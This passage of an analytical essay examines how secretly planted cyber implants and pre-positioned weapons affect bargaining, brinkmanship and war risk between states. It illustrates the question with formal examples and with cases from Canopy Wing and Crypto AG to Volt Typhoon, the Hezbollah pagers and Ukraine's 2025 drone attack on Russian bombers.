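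Suppose B has found the implant but cannot remove it, and the implant helps A only if A strikes first. A wins with probability 0.9 if it attacks first, and 0.5 if B does. A needs a share of at least 0.8 to refrain from attacking, but B would attack rather than let A have more than 0.6. No deal is stable, even though neither side has any secrets left, because no share satisfies both. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the advantage of striking first replaces the secret gain.

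Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. He doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to rule out every deal. Even European leaders in July 1914, who had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, did not reason this way. Such an advantage more likely narrows the range of deals and so makes other problems harder to solve.

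The same thing can happen if B will finish its repairs next year. Suppose that the prize yields 1 every year, that each year's delay reduces the value of a payment by a tenth, and that a war would settle ownership for good. The prize is then worth 10 in total. If A attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9. If it waits, B can give it at most 1 this year. From next year the two will be evenly matched, and B will need to concede only about 0.49 a year to keep A from attacking. Those future concessions are worth about 4.4 today, so A would get at most about 5.4 from peace, compared with 8.9 from war.

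B would promise A more than 0.49 a year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once its forces worked again. Fearon suggests that a state about to grow stronger can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up a source of its future strength. For B, this might mean surrendering a strategic position before it completes the repairs. But the concession must be irreversible, and B must trust A not to use it to make further demands.

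### Disasters too costly to fight over

This bargaining model does not describe a nuclear crisis very well. If a war would do more combined damage to the two sides than the prize is worth, an implant that only improves A's chance of winning cannot meet the condition for bargaining to fail, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. But an implant can still affect brinkmanship by changing how much risk a leader is willing to run.

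Let prevailing be worth 1, yielding 0, and a collision −L. Suppose a side that stands firm collides with probability r and otherwise prevails. Its expected payoff is then (1 − r) − rL, which is better than yielding when r is below 1/(1 + L). If a collision would be nine times as bad for a side as prevailing would be good (L = 9), that side will accept a risk of up to 10%.

At first, both sides have an L of 9. A then installs an implant that would stop most of B's missiles from launching, which cuts A's L to 1. A will now accept a risk of up to 50%, while B still thinks A's limit is 10%.

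Suppose B puts its forces on alert in a way that creates a 30% chance of disaster if neither side backs down. B expects A to yield at once because it thinks A will tolerate a risk of only 10%, but A stands firm. Both sides now face a 30% risk. B would not have created that risk had it known about the implant, because 30% is also far above B's own limit. The implant changes A's response only to risks between 10% and 50%, since A would stand firm at lower risks without it and yields at higher risks even with it.

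A moderate suspicion may not stop B. If B puts the chance of an implant at one in five, it will estimate the chance of a collision at a fifth of 30%, or 6%, which is within its limit. B may back down once it sees A holding firm, which would end the danger, but this will take longer if B at first mistakes A's firmness for a bluff.

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, analyse a fuller version of this contest. Each side decides how far to let a confrontation escalate before it concedes, and disaster strikes at a random point. A side's benefit from prevailing in their model corresponds to 1/L here, so the implant raises A's benefit from 1/9 to 1. When both sides have more to gain, they hold out longer and a peaceful end becomes less likely. This is true even though each side knows the range of benefits the other might have, so greater willingness to run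 risks is dangerous even when it is not a complete surprise.

Sorokin and Winter also find that peace becomes more likely when two similar sides each learn more accurately what prevailing is worth to them, provided neither becomes more optimistic on average. An implant works against this, since B no longer knows what a collision would mean for it. But the result may not apply to implants, because the model treats each side's value as independent of the other's, whereas a single implant changes the prospects of both. And if the two sides are unequal to begin with, better information on one side can make peace less likely.

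### What models of hidden strength and hidden attack add

The worked examples take the secret as given, but A chose to create it. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* examines that choice in a large class of models in which two states build up their forces before they bargain. The states begin with no private information, but each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how strong it has become, even though this creates a risk of war.

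A strong state may go further and pretend to be weak. In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength makes a demand, and an opponent that refuses can pay to reinforce before they fight. A large demand reveals strength and prompts the opponent to prepare. A strong state therefore sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make. It gets less from bargaining but keeps the benefit of surprise if war comes anyway.

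Slantchev developed the model to explain China's conduct in Korea in 1950. China wanted to keep American forces away from its border, yet it hid the troops that might have deterred them. In late November the American command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", but more than 300,000 soldiers had crossed into North Korea. Troops in the open would have been a clearer warning, but also an easy target for American aircraft.

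A state with an implant has a similar reason to hold back. If A suddenly demands 0.8 of a prize that it used to share equally, B may start to search its own networks. A could avoid this by asking for less, which would leave B with even fewer clues than in the simple model.

Slantchev finds that the more A stands to gain from surprise, the less often it should pretend, because its opponent also knows how bad a surprise would be and takes precautions on weaker evidence. Suppose that B can cancel the implant by switching to a back-up way of sending launch orders, but that switching leaves B worse off by 0.05. If war is coming and the implant adds 0.4 to A's chance of winning, the switch is worthwhile when q × 0.4 is greater than 0.05, or q is above 1/8. If the implant adds only 0.1, the switch is worthwhile only when q is above 1/2. A powerful implant therefore makes B slower to offer concessions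 but quicker to take precautions. The danger is greatest where B has no precaution worth taking.

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) shows that a hidden attack can also make its victim too cautious. In the model, B is working on a project such as a weapons programme and judges its prospects from test results. A threatens sanctions if B continues, and may secretly sabotage the tests so that the project looks worse than it is.

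Suppose that success is worth 1 to B, that the sanctions would cost it 0.3, and that sabotage halves the apparent chance of success. If sabotage were impossible, B would give up whenever its tests showed a chance below 30%. Now suppose B thinks it equally likely that A is sabotaging the tests and that it is not. If the tests show 20%, the real figure might be 20% or 40%, so B takes the average of 30% and is just willing to give up. When A really is sabotaging the tests, B therefore abandons projects with a real chance of up to 40%. (The paper's formula ignores what the test result itself reveals about sabotage. If every real chance of success was equally likely at the start, a low result makes sabotage more probable, and the 40% becomes 36%.)

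The benefit to A disappears as B grows more suspicious. If B is sure that its tests are sabotaged, it doubles every result and gives up when the real chance is below 30%, as it would have done without sabotage. A then has to keep funding attacks that gain it nothing, because if it stopped, B would go on doubling results that were now accurate and would persist with any project whose real chance was above 15%.

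This seems to contradict Gartzke and Lindsay, who expect a hidden attack to leave the victim overconfident, but the effect depends on what the victim can observe. Stuxnet made centrifuges fail, so Iranian officials began to doubt their own engineers. An implant that stays dormant until war begins causes no failures beforehand, so its victim has no reason for doubt. By this reasoning, sabotage that spoils a rival's missile tests should make the rival more cautious in a crisis, while code that would block only a real launch should make the rival too bold.

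The models also differ on whether a reputation for hacking helps a state. In the one-offer example, an A without an implant does very well when B is highly suspicious, because B offers it 0.8 instead of 0.4. In the model by Vićić and colleagues, a state that cannot attack is always worse off if B suspects it can, because B explains away bad results that are accurate. They advise states to be very careful about persuading others that they have capabilities they lack. A reputation seems to help when it makes the victim doubt forces that appear sound, and to hurt when it lets the victim explain away failures it can see.

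*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) comes closest to the situation that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. In this version of Chicken, players can launch pre-emptive cyber attacks on each other's nuclear command systems. If only one player has advanced cyber capabilities and both know it, the advantage is stabilising because the stronger player stands firm. If the players are unsure about each other's capabilities, the same advantage can make conflict either more or less likely, depending on their initial beliefs. This supports the view that secrecy matters, but not a general rule that a one-sided hidden advantage leads to war.

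Soper also finds that conflict is more likely when both players have advanced cyber capabilities, whether or not they know about each other's. Gartzke and Lindsay expected conflict to be less likely between two strong states, because each could protect its own networks. The two analyses probably differ because they define strength differently. Skill in attack makes a crisis between equals more dangerous, while skill in defence makes it safer, and the leading cyber powers have both. Neither analysis can determine which matters more between the United States and Russia, because that depends on how well each can break into the other's command system, which both governments keep secret.

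## Cold War cases of secret advantages over nuclear forces

Governments seldom disclose a hidden advantage over a rival, but spies, defectors and old files have exposed a few from the Cold War. In two of these cases, the United States had an advantage over Soviet nuclear forces that it believed it would lose by revealing it.

Some Americans saw the danger at the time. In 1982 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research institute, whether revealing secret capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. Lewis (1989) reasoned in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* that the better the United States hid its most important capabilities, the more the Soviet Union might overrate its own forces. Decades later, Gartzke and Lindsay made much the same argument about hacking. But Lewis also allowed that a cautious enemy that respected American technology might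 instead become more fearful of what it could not see.

### Canopy Wing

By the early 1980s American planners knew that communications were the weak point of their nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay quote a declassified history in which a task group of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile" in 1979. Many American war games began with Soviet warheads hitting Washington and others exploding high over Nebraska to knock out power and telephone networks. Paul Bracken, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), explains that after such an attack the United States would have had to strike back with a damaged and poorly coordinated force.

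Canopy Wing was reportedly an American programme to disrupt Soviet command. According to documents Gartzke and Lindsay cite, tiny carbon fibres and chemical weapons would short-circuit communications and weapons systems. Jamming would block messages just before an attack so the Soviet Union could not respond, and precision weapons would destroy command bunkers. Computers would imitate the voices of Soviet controllers and send false orders to aircraft and submarines. The transmitters of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, which broadcast to the Soviet bloc, would add to the interference.

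Canopy Wing resembled a pre-positioned compromise in that it depended on flaws the Soviet Union could repair once it learned of them, but none of these measures required planting anything in Soviet equipment beforehand. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) consider the programme a clear case for secrecy, because it might have been very valuable in a war and the Soviet Union could have countered it fairly easily.

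An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about Canopy Wing, allegedly from a source in NATO. The leak may be linked to James Hall, a US Army warrant officer who was recruited in 1982 and sold secrets to the Soviets and East Germans. After Hall's conviction, a Los Angeles Times item, *The Nation* (1989), repeated a report that he had ruined a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars and meant to exploit weak links in Soviet communications. That description fits Canopy Wing, but the item does not name the programme, so the connection is only a guess.

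Lindsay writes that the Soviet Union changed its communications protocols after the leak. But Green and Long say only that the Soviet Union may have fixed the flaws in its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

The evidence for the whole episode is thin. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy but consistent with other American counterforce programmes of the period. The story comes mainly from East German intelligence, whose foreign branch destroyed most of its files on the eve of German unification, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Even genuine documents might have described measures that the United States was only considering. The spy and the spy's handlers also had an interest in making the material sound important.

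### The hunt for Soviet missile submarines

American tracking of Soviet missile submarines is better documented. Submarines are supposed to be the safest part of a nuclear force, since an enemy has to find them before destroying them. During the 1960s the United States was very successful at finding the Soviet ones.

In a podcast interview with the journal International Security (2021), Austin Long explained why the United States guarded this ability so closely. Submarine movements gave it good warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, and it had few other sources of such warning. It also expected that once the Soviet Union understood the problem, Moscow would fix it quite easily, for example by building quieter submarines.

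John Walker, who led a spy ring in the US Navy, gave the secret to the Soviet Union. The public heard nothing about it, and the United States took some time to work out what had happened. The Soviet navy had been sending its missile submarines close to the American coast. It then built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines nearer home, where its other forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of the advantage it had lost.

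Walker's spying may be only part of the reason for this change. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that Western tracking gave the Soviet navy a reason to stay close to home, but points out that longer-range missiles made this possible and that the Soviets had always preferred a defensive position. They might eventually have withdrawn the submarines without Walker's help.

Long and Green argue more generally that second-strike forces were much more vulnerable than most analysts believe, because American efforts to find submarines and mobile missiles worked better than those analysts think. If so, Soviet leaders in the 1960s were somewhat like the state with fifty missiles in the opening example, because they did not know that their rival had a good chance of destroying the weapons they relied on.

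The resemblance is limited because by the late 1960s the Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles, which could have destroyed American cities whatever happened to its submarines. In the brinkmanship example, A becomes bolder because its implant greatly reduces the harm it expects from a collision. The United States could not have reduced its expected harm that much by finding the submarines unless it could also have destroyed or disabled most of the land-based missiles. The submarine case shows that a state can be badly mistaken about part of its second-strike force for years, but it is a weak test of whether such a mistake leads to war.

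The same spy ring gave the Soviet Union its own hidden advantage. In a study of Soviet fears in the early 1980s, the CIA (1997) says Walker greatly improved the Soviet ability to read American naval communications. Each superpower therefore had some secret insight into the other's navy, and each may have thought its own fleet was safer than it was.

### The rigged machines of Crypto AG

Both of these American advantages leaked, but a compromise can stay secret for decades. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, including India's and Pakistan's. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the firm in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The CIA kept its stake until 2018.

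This was a supply-chain compromise, because the flaw was already in the machines when customers bought them. It lasted so long partly because its owners used it only for spying. Reading a message does not alter it, so customers could use a rigged machine for years without noticing a fault. An implant that blocks launch orders, by contrast, would probably be discovered the first time it worked. The Soviet Union and China did not buy the machines, so the case is weak evidence about nuclear deterrence between the great powers. But it shows that a state can build a flaw into equipment that its targets trust with their most sensitive messages, and that the flaw can remain useful despite occasional suspicion.

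### When states choose to reveal a secret

Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability of this kind if the state could replace it and the opponent would find it hard to counter. Scholars had often assumed that states would always conceal such capabilities. Canopy Wing and the submarine tracking of the 1960s met neither of Green and Long's conditions, and the United States kept both secret.

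American conduct after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 also fits the theory. The Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that the Soviet Union was lying about the incident. Intercepting low-level voice traffic was useful, but the United States had other sources. To prevent further interception, the Soviet Union would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption, and its powerful Air Defence Forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

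Green and Long's main evidence is the history of submarine tracking, because American policy on disclosure changed while the tracking itself stayed broadly the same. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and naval leaders began discussing this publicly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much the Soviet Union learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long considers the effort fairly effective.

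The comparison between the two periods is suggestive, but the United States also had less to lose by discussing the subject in the 1980s, because Walker had already told the Soviet Union about the earlier tracking. That alone might explain some of the new openness. One country's handling of one activity also cannot establish a general rule. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes further disclosures, about bombers, stealth aircraft and a missile-defence experiment, but these were American too.

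The history of stealth aircraft suggests that a state can reveal part of a secret capability and hide the rest. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth technology worked but fed it false information about how it worked. French intelligence had obtained a file on what the KGB was trying to steal, which helped the Americans decide what to plant. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union knew enough to anticipate stealth weapons but had no system for countering them.

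A state could try something similar with an implant by causing a small failure in the rival's forces and hiding the method. This would be riskier than it was with stealth, because Soviet engineers who knew stealth aircraft existed still had to invent a radar that could detect them, while engineers who learn of a planted fault can start by searching the system or replacing it.

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long, discusses the risk that disclosure will help technology spread. A capability revealed to impress one rival becomes visible to other states, which may copy it or protect themselves against it. This risk would make some disclosures less attractive even when both of Green and Long's conditions are met. It may be especially high for a software flaw, since a third state could use the same flaw against the state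 that revealed it.

Green and Long's theory is a weaker answer to Gartzke and Lindsay than it may seem, because it mostly concerns peacetime. Long sees only limited value in revealing a capability during a crisis, because the opponent can fix the flaw and reopen the dispute unless the revealing state has already secured a lasting political gain. Lewis reached a similar conclusion in 1989 and gave two further reasons. Technical experts might understand what they had been shown but fail to convey its importance to their leaders. Leaders who felt they had no political choice might also go ahead even after learning that the military balance was worse than they had thought.

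States can sometimes reveal a capability that is replaceable and hard to counter, but access to a rival's launch system is likely to be neither. The cyber commitment problem therefore still applies in the situation that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most.

### Did a hidden advantage make a crisis worse?

In none of these cases is one side known to have stood firm in a crisis because of a secret advantage while the other stood firm because it was unaware of that advantage. The closest to a dangerous crisis was the war scare of 1983, when the Soviets seem to have been too fearful.

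In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet leaders were especially worried about new American missiles, due to arrive in Europe in late 1983, that could reach their command centres very quickly. That November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union loaded nuclear bombs onto fighter jets in East Germany, according to The War Zone's *New Docs Show 1983 NATO Exercise Led To The Soviets Arming 100 Jets*.

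Secret American activity may have contributed to this fear. The CIA study found that the Soviet Union was also reacting to naval and air operations near its borders in which American forces used deception to get past its warning systems. Some of these operations were meant as psychological pressure. But the activity affected Soviet leaders because they noticed some of it. Their response was closer to the use-or-lose pressure that Cimbala describes than to the false confidence that Gartzke and Lindsay predict. Benjamin Fischer, a contributor to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the logic of RYaN points to a plan to strike first if warned of an attack.

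Canopy Wing probably did not cause the Soviet fear of a surprise nuclear attack. RYaN, the Soviet operation to detect preparations for such an attack, began in May 1981. If Hall was the source of the leak, the Canopy Wing documents arrived too late to inspire that fear, but they could still have made it worse.

Historians also disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Some consider 1983 the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger has been exaggerated. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told his colleagues that he did not think the United States would dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Many East German officers working on the alert thought it was a waste of time.

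Soviet commanders who feared an American attack might still have made the mistake that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, by trusting communications links that the United States knew how to jam. They would then have overestimated both the threat and their ability to answer it, and it is hard to say whether this would have made them more cautious.

Gartzke and Lindsay also expect hostility to grow when a state discovers and repairs a compromise during a crisis. The Soviet Union seems to have discovered and repaired compromises twice. It redesigned part of its forces in response to the loss of its submarines' secrecy, and any repairs after Canopy Wing came shortly before relations with the United States improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. Neither case is strong evidence against the prediction, because the discoveries were apparently made in calmer conditions and Gorbachev had many other reasons for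 seeking better relations.

#### Why the absence of war proves little

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but this would not be surprising even if hidden advantages had made one more likely. Suppose the superpowers went through ten crises, each with a 1% chance of ending in war. They would get through all ten about 90% of the time. If hidden advantages doubled the risk to 2% per crisis, they would still get through about 82% of the time. A peaceful outcome is therefore very little evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 2%, and Gartzke and Lindsay claim only a slight increase in risk.

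The calculation also assumes that hidden advantages were present in every crisis, and nobody outside a few governments knows whether they were. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* notes that researchers have no large database of cases in which someone compromised a nuclear command system. A proper test would compare crises with and without a relevant secret.

The cases that have become public are probably unrepresentative. Canopy Wing and the submarine tracking became known partly because spies betrayed them, and the same betrayals gave the Soviet Union a chance to fix its weaknesses before a crisis exposed them. An advantage that stayed hidden throughout a crisis would be a much better test of the argument, but it is more likely to still be secret, because a government has little reason to reveal a method, even decades later, if it might work again.

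Even good diplomatic records may not mention a secret that influenced one person in a crisis meeting. Green and Long describe how the United States splits its most sensitive programmes into compartments, so that very few people know about all of them. In some classified war games, players learn only that an unnamed capability, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exists and will work.

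Secrecy compartments may also weaken the effect that Gartzke and Lindsay predict. A leader who has never heard of an implant cannot become bolder because of it, and one who has heard only vague assurances may not rely on it. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A leader who trusts such a weapon anyway may also be overconfident.

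More documents may eventually help, but probably more on the American side than the Soviet. American archives could one day show that a president took a harder line because of a secret advantage. Showing that Soviet leaders would have given way had they known about the advantage would require evidence of their private calculations, and those records are mainly in Moscow. Fischer thinks Russia is unlikely to declassify new material on RYaN, and East Germany's surviving files mostly record what its officers collected and were told to look for.

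## Recent operations that planted access or weapons in advance

Several recent operations became public far sooner than the Cold War programmes did, in some cases because the attacker used what it had planted. This makes it easier to see how victims respond when they learn of a compromise. But only two of the cases involve nuclear forces: reported American interference with North Korean missiles, and a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025. The last column of the table shows which of Gartzke and Lindsay's six outcomes each case fits.

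| Operation | What the attacker planted | Aimed at nuclear forces? | Public evidence | Place among the six outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Code in Iran's centrifuge controls | No | Strong on the code, weaker on its authors | Undetected (war), then found and removed (spiral) |
| Nitro Zeus | Implants in Iranian networks | No | Anonymous sources | Undetected (war), if real |
| "Left of launch" in North Korea | Unknown | Yes | Official plans, anonymous reports of use | Unclear |
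| Volt Typhoon | Access to American infrastructure | Not as far as is known | Official assessments and private research | Found but not fully removed (coercion, or use-or-lose) |
| Hezbollah pagers | Explosives in pagers and radios | No | Strong on the attack, anonymous on its timing | Undetected (war), but close to discovery |
| Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers | Drones hidden in lorries | Yes | Strong on the attack, disputed on the damage | Undetected (war), in a war already under way |
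| Israeli attack on Iran, 2025 | Drones and other weapons inside Iran | No | Mostly Israeli accounts | Undetected (war) |

### Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus

Stuxnet made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A security firm in Belarus found the code in 2010, and researchers later traced an early version to 2007 or before. *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021) cites forensic evidence that development took at least five years. Anyone can study the code, so there is little doubt about what it did. The American and Israeli governments have never formally admitted writing it, and the evidence that they did comes largely from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times.

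Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Stuxnet attacked a programme that might one day have produced them. Gartzke and Lindsay would expect hostility to grow once Iranian engineers had removed the code, and Iran's behaviour online fits that prediction. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis write that Iran's hackers had focused almost entirely on dissidents until then. Afterwards Iran rushed to expand its cyber forces and carried out a long series of attacks on American banks. The hostility still had limits, and in 2015 Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers.

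Nitro Zeus was reportedly the American plan for a war with Iran if diplomacy failed. David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti described it in The New York Times in February 2016, after the makers of a documentary about Stuxnet learned of it. According to their sources, the United States meant to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid, and had put implants in Iranian networks to prepare. It shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement. The US government has not confirmed the account, and there is no public sign that Iran found the implants.

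If the account is right, the United States negotiated with a hidden military advantage and still reached a deal, which is weak evidence against Gartzke and Lindsay. But in the bargaining model, a secret advantage rules out every deal only if it raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Iran already knew it would lose an air war against the United States, so the implants probably did not raise the American chance of winning by that much. They would mainly have made the first days of a war easier.

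### Sabotaging missiles before launch

American officials use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it takes off, and the United States officially plans to develop methods for doing so. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) quotes Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, who told Congress that these methods would reduce the burden on missile interceptors, which are used only after the enemy has fired. A cyberattack on a missile would probably have to happen before launch, and the attacker would almost certainly need to have already broken into the missile system.

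The evidence that the United States has done this to North Korea is weaker. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme in 2014. In 2016, seven of eight flight tests of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed. Sabotage could explain some of those failures, but new missiles often fail, and no public evidence shows whether sabotage caused any of them. North Korea then switched to a different engine and in 2017 tested missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. If there was sabotage, the new design may have stopped it from working even if North Korean engineers never found it.

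The newspaper's report appeared shortly before a nuclear crisis. For much of 2017 the American and North Korean leaders threatened each other while the missile tests continued, and in 2018 they met. Gartzke and Lindsay worried most about this pair of states, which did not go to war. But the crisis is a poor test of the theory, because outsiders do not know whether the United States could have blocked a real launch or what North Korea's leaders believed about it. The case could have been a false alarm, in which those leaders feared sabotage that did not exist, or the more dangerous case of an undetected compromise, in which the access was real and they thought their missiles were sound.

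Futter worried more about the effect on China and Russia. They can count American interceptors but not American exploits, and they cannot learn which missiles those exploits would work against. Futter expected this uncertainty to encourage China to build more nuclear weapons and to reconsider its promise never to use them first. China has since enlarged its arsenal considerably, though it still publicly maintains that promise. It had other reasons to expand, including American interceptors and precision weapons.

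Futter reports that in the 1990s the United States discovered a backdoor into the naval broadcasts that carry nuclear launch orders. There is no public evidence that an enemy planted it or knew about it, but its existence suggests that the opening example of blocked launch orders is not technically absurd.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon's intrusions on Guam and the American mainland began in mid-2021, according to Bamber and Shelley. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, exposed the group in May 2023. Some of the access may be older, since Chinese hackers had been inside some major systems for "at least five years", according to an official advisory cited in Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024).

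American agencies say the purpose of the intrusions is to prepare for attack, for example in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, issued with the National Security Agency and the FBI. The known targets are mostly civilian. DiMolfetta's unnamed sources say the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities. The department looks after American nuclear warheads, but it also runs many laboratories and offices unrelated to them, so this is not evidence of access to nuclear forces.

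Volt Typhoon continued its campaign after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group had used to disguise its traffic. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, found the group instead linking hijacked routers and office equipment into short-lived chains. The group can build a new chain in less than two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, water and energy companies and emergency services.

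These chains lead into a target but are separate from the foothold inside it, so a utility that learns of an intrusion can still expel the hackers, though they can return by another route. American authorities continue to attack such routes. In August 2026 they disrupted a China-backed campaign that had used compromised devices for years, according to Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. Michael Horka, who led the Black Lotus Labs research, told Kapko that Volt Typhoon's system is hard to disrupt because there is no single network to take down.

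#### What Chinese officials reportedly said in private

American and Chinese officials discussed the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese side had acknowledged them in remarks it called "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) names the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry. A former American official said that most of the US delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. Some headlines were firmer than the Journal's reporting, including SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. China publicly denies responsibility.

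If the Americans understood Wang correctly, China was trying to gain some leverage from access that its target had already discovered. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this is possible when the victim cannot repair the damage in time. The case also meets Green and Long's two conditions for revealing a secret capability, since the group can replace what it loses and its victims struggle to keep it out. China did not have to reveal any technical detail, because Microsoft and the American government had already published a great deal.

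There is no public evidence that the warning changed American policy on Taiwan. It may have failed or been too vague to succeed. Such a threat could also take effect only later, when a president deciding whether to defend the island wonders how many cities would lose power.

Exposure does not seem to have pushed the hackers to use their access hastily either. No public report describes Volt Typhoon cutting off power or water since its discovery. China has had no war in which such an attack would help, and a group that can break in again has little reason to act just because it is about to lose one foothold. The pressure to act would be greater if a crisis began and the United States started to disconnect or replace its equipment faster than the hackers could break back in.

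Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, collected the calls and messages of senior officials. According to SecurityWeek, American officials regard it as similar to their own spying, but regard Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation. The United States could distinguish spying from preparation for attack, even though both begin in the same way, because it had years to study the hackers and saw which systems they chose to enter.

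### The Hezbollah pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Hezbollah's radios began to explode the next day. Naharnet's *Israel staged attack after Hezbollah members 'raised suspicions' over pagers* reported an early count of at least 12 dead, including two children, and about 2,800 wounded. Israel did not admit responsibility at first (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu admitted it that November.

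Fortune (2024) summarises an account of the operation that former agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later gave on American television. About ten years earlier, the Mossad had begun selling radios with explosives inside to Hezbollah, through companies that hid the seller's identity. It added the explosive pagers in 2022, after learning that Hezbollah was buying pagers from a Taiwanese company. Hezbollah had encouraged its members to use simple devices because it feared Israeli surveillance, but this sensible precaution exposed it to sabotaged devices.

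Israel could not have used the pagers as a threat, because Hezbollah would have thrown them away. This is the commitment problem that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, though Hezbollah had no nuclear weapons and the operation involved hardly any hacking.

#### Did fear of discovery hasten the attack?

Israel set off the pagers because it feared Hezbollah might have discovered the operation, according to three unnamed American officials cited in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024). One called it "a use it or lose it moment". Al-Monitor reported that at least two Hezbollah members had become suspicious and that Israel had meant to wait until just before a full-scale war, according to a summary by JNS, a Jewish news agency. The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* relays a later,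 more detailed account from the New York Times. In that account, Israel learned on 11 September that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection, and Netanyahu met his security chiefs on 16 September, the day before the pagers exploded, to decide whether to use them.

The accounts agree on the main point but differ on what raised the alarm. All of them depend on anonymous sources, and many other articles just repeat Axios. The American official was also passing on the reason Israel had given Washington, and Israel had some interest in presenting the attack as forced on it because American officials were worried about a wider war. Still, the detailed version cites four Israeli security officials as saying that the choice was between using the pagers and losing them, which makes it more likely that the fear was real.

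Fear of discovery probably affected the timing more than the decision to fight. The Times of Israel also relays a report that the head of the Mossad and military intelligence chiefs were already urging a short campaign against Hezbollah in August. But timing can matter, because an attacker that has used a one-time weapon has good reason to press on before the victim recovers. Within two weeks of the explosions, Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and sent troops into Lebanon.

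Here the use-or-lose pressure fell on the attacker, as in one of the routes Lindsay lists. For this to happen, Israel only had to think that the victim might find the explosives.

The pager operation differs from Volt Typhoon mostly in how hard the access would be to replace. Israel had spent years getting one set of devices into its enemy's hands and could not expect to do it again, whereas the Chinese group can enter through other equipment. Many implants in a nuclear command system would probably be as hard to replace as the pagers, because access to such a system is so difficult to obtain.

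It is less clear whether the hidden weapon made Hezbollah too bold. Hezbollah had been firing at Israel since October 2023, apparently believing it could keep the fighting limited. It might have stopped if it had known Israel could injure thousands of its members in an afternoon. But its leaders also misjudged how far Israel was willing to go, and they might have made that mistake even if Israel had had no secret weapon.

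### Weapons smuggled in before the strikes of 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia. The drones were hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near the bases. Ukraine said it had prepared the operation for more than a year and a half, used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit about half that many and destroyed around ten. The losses included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

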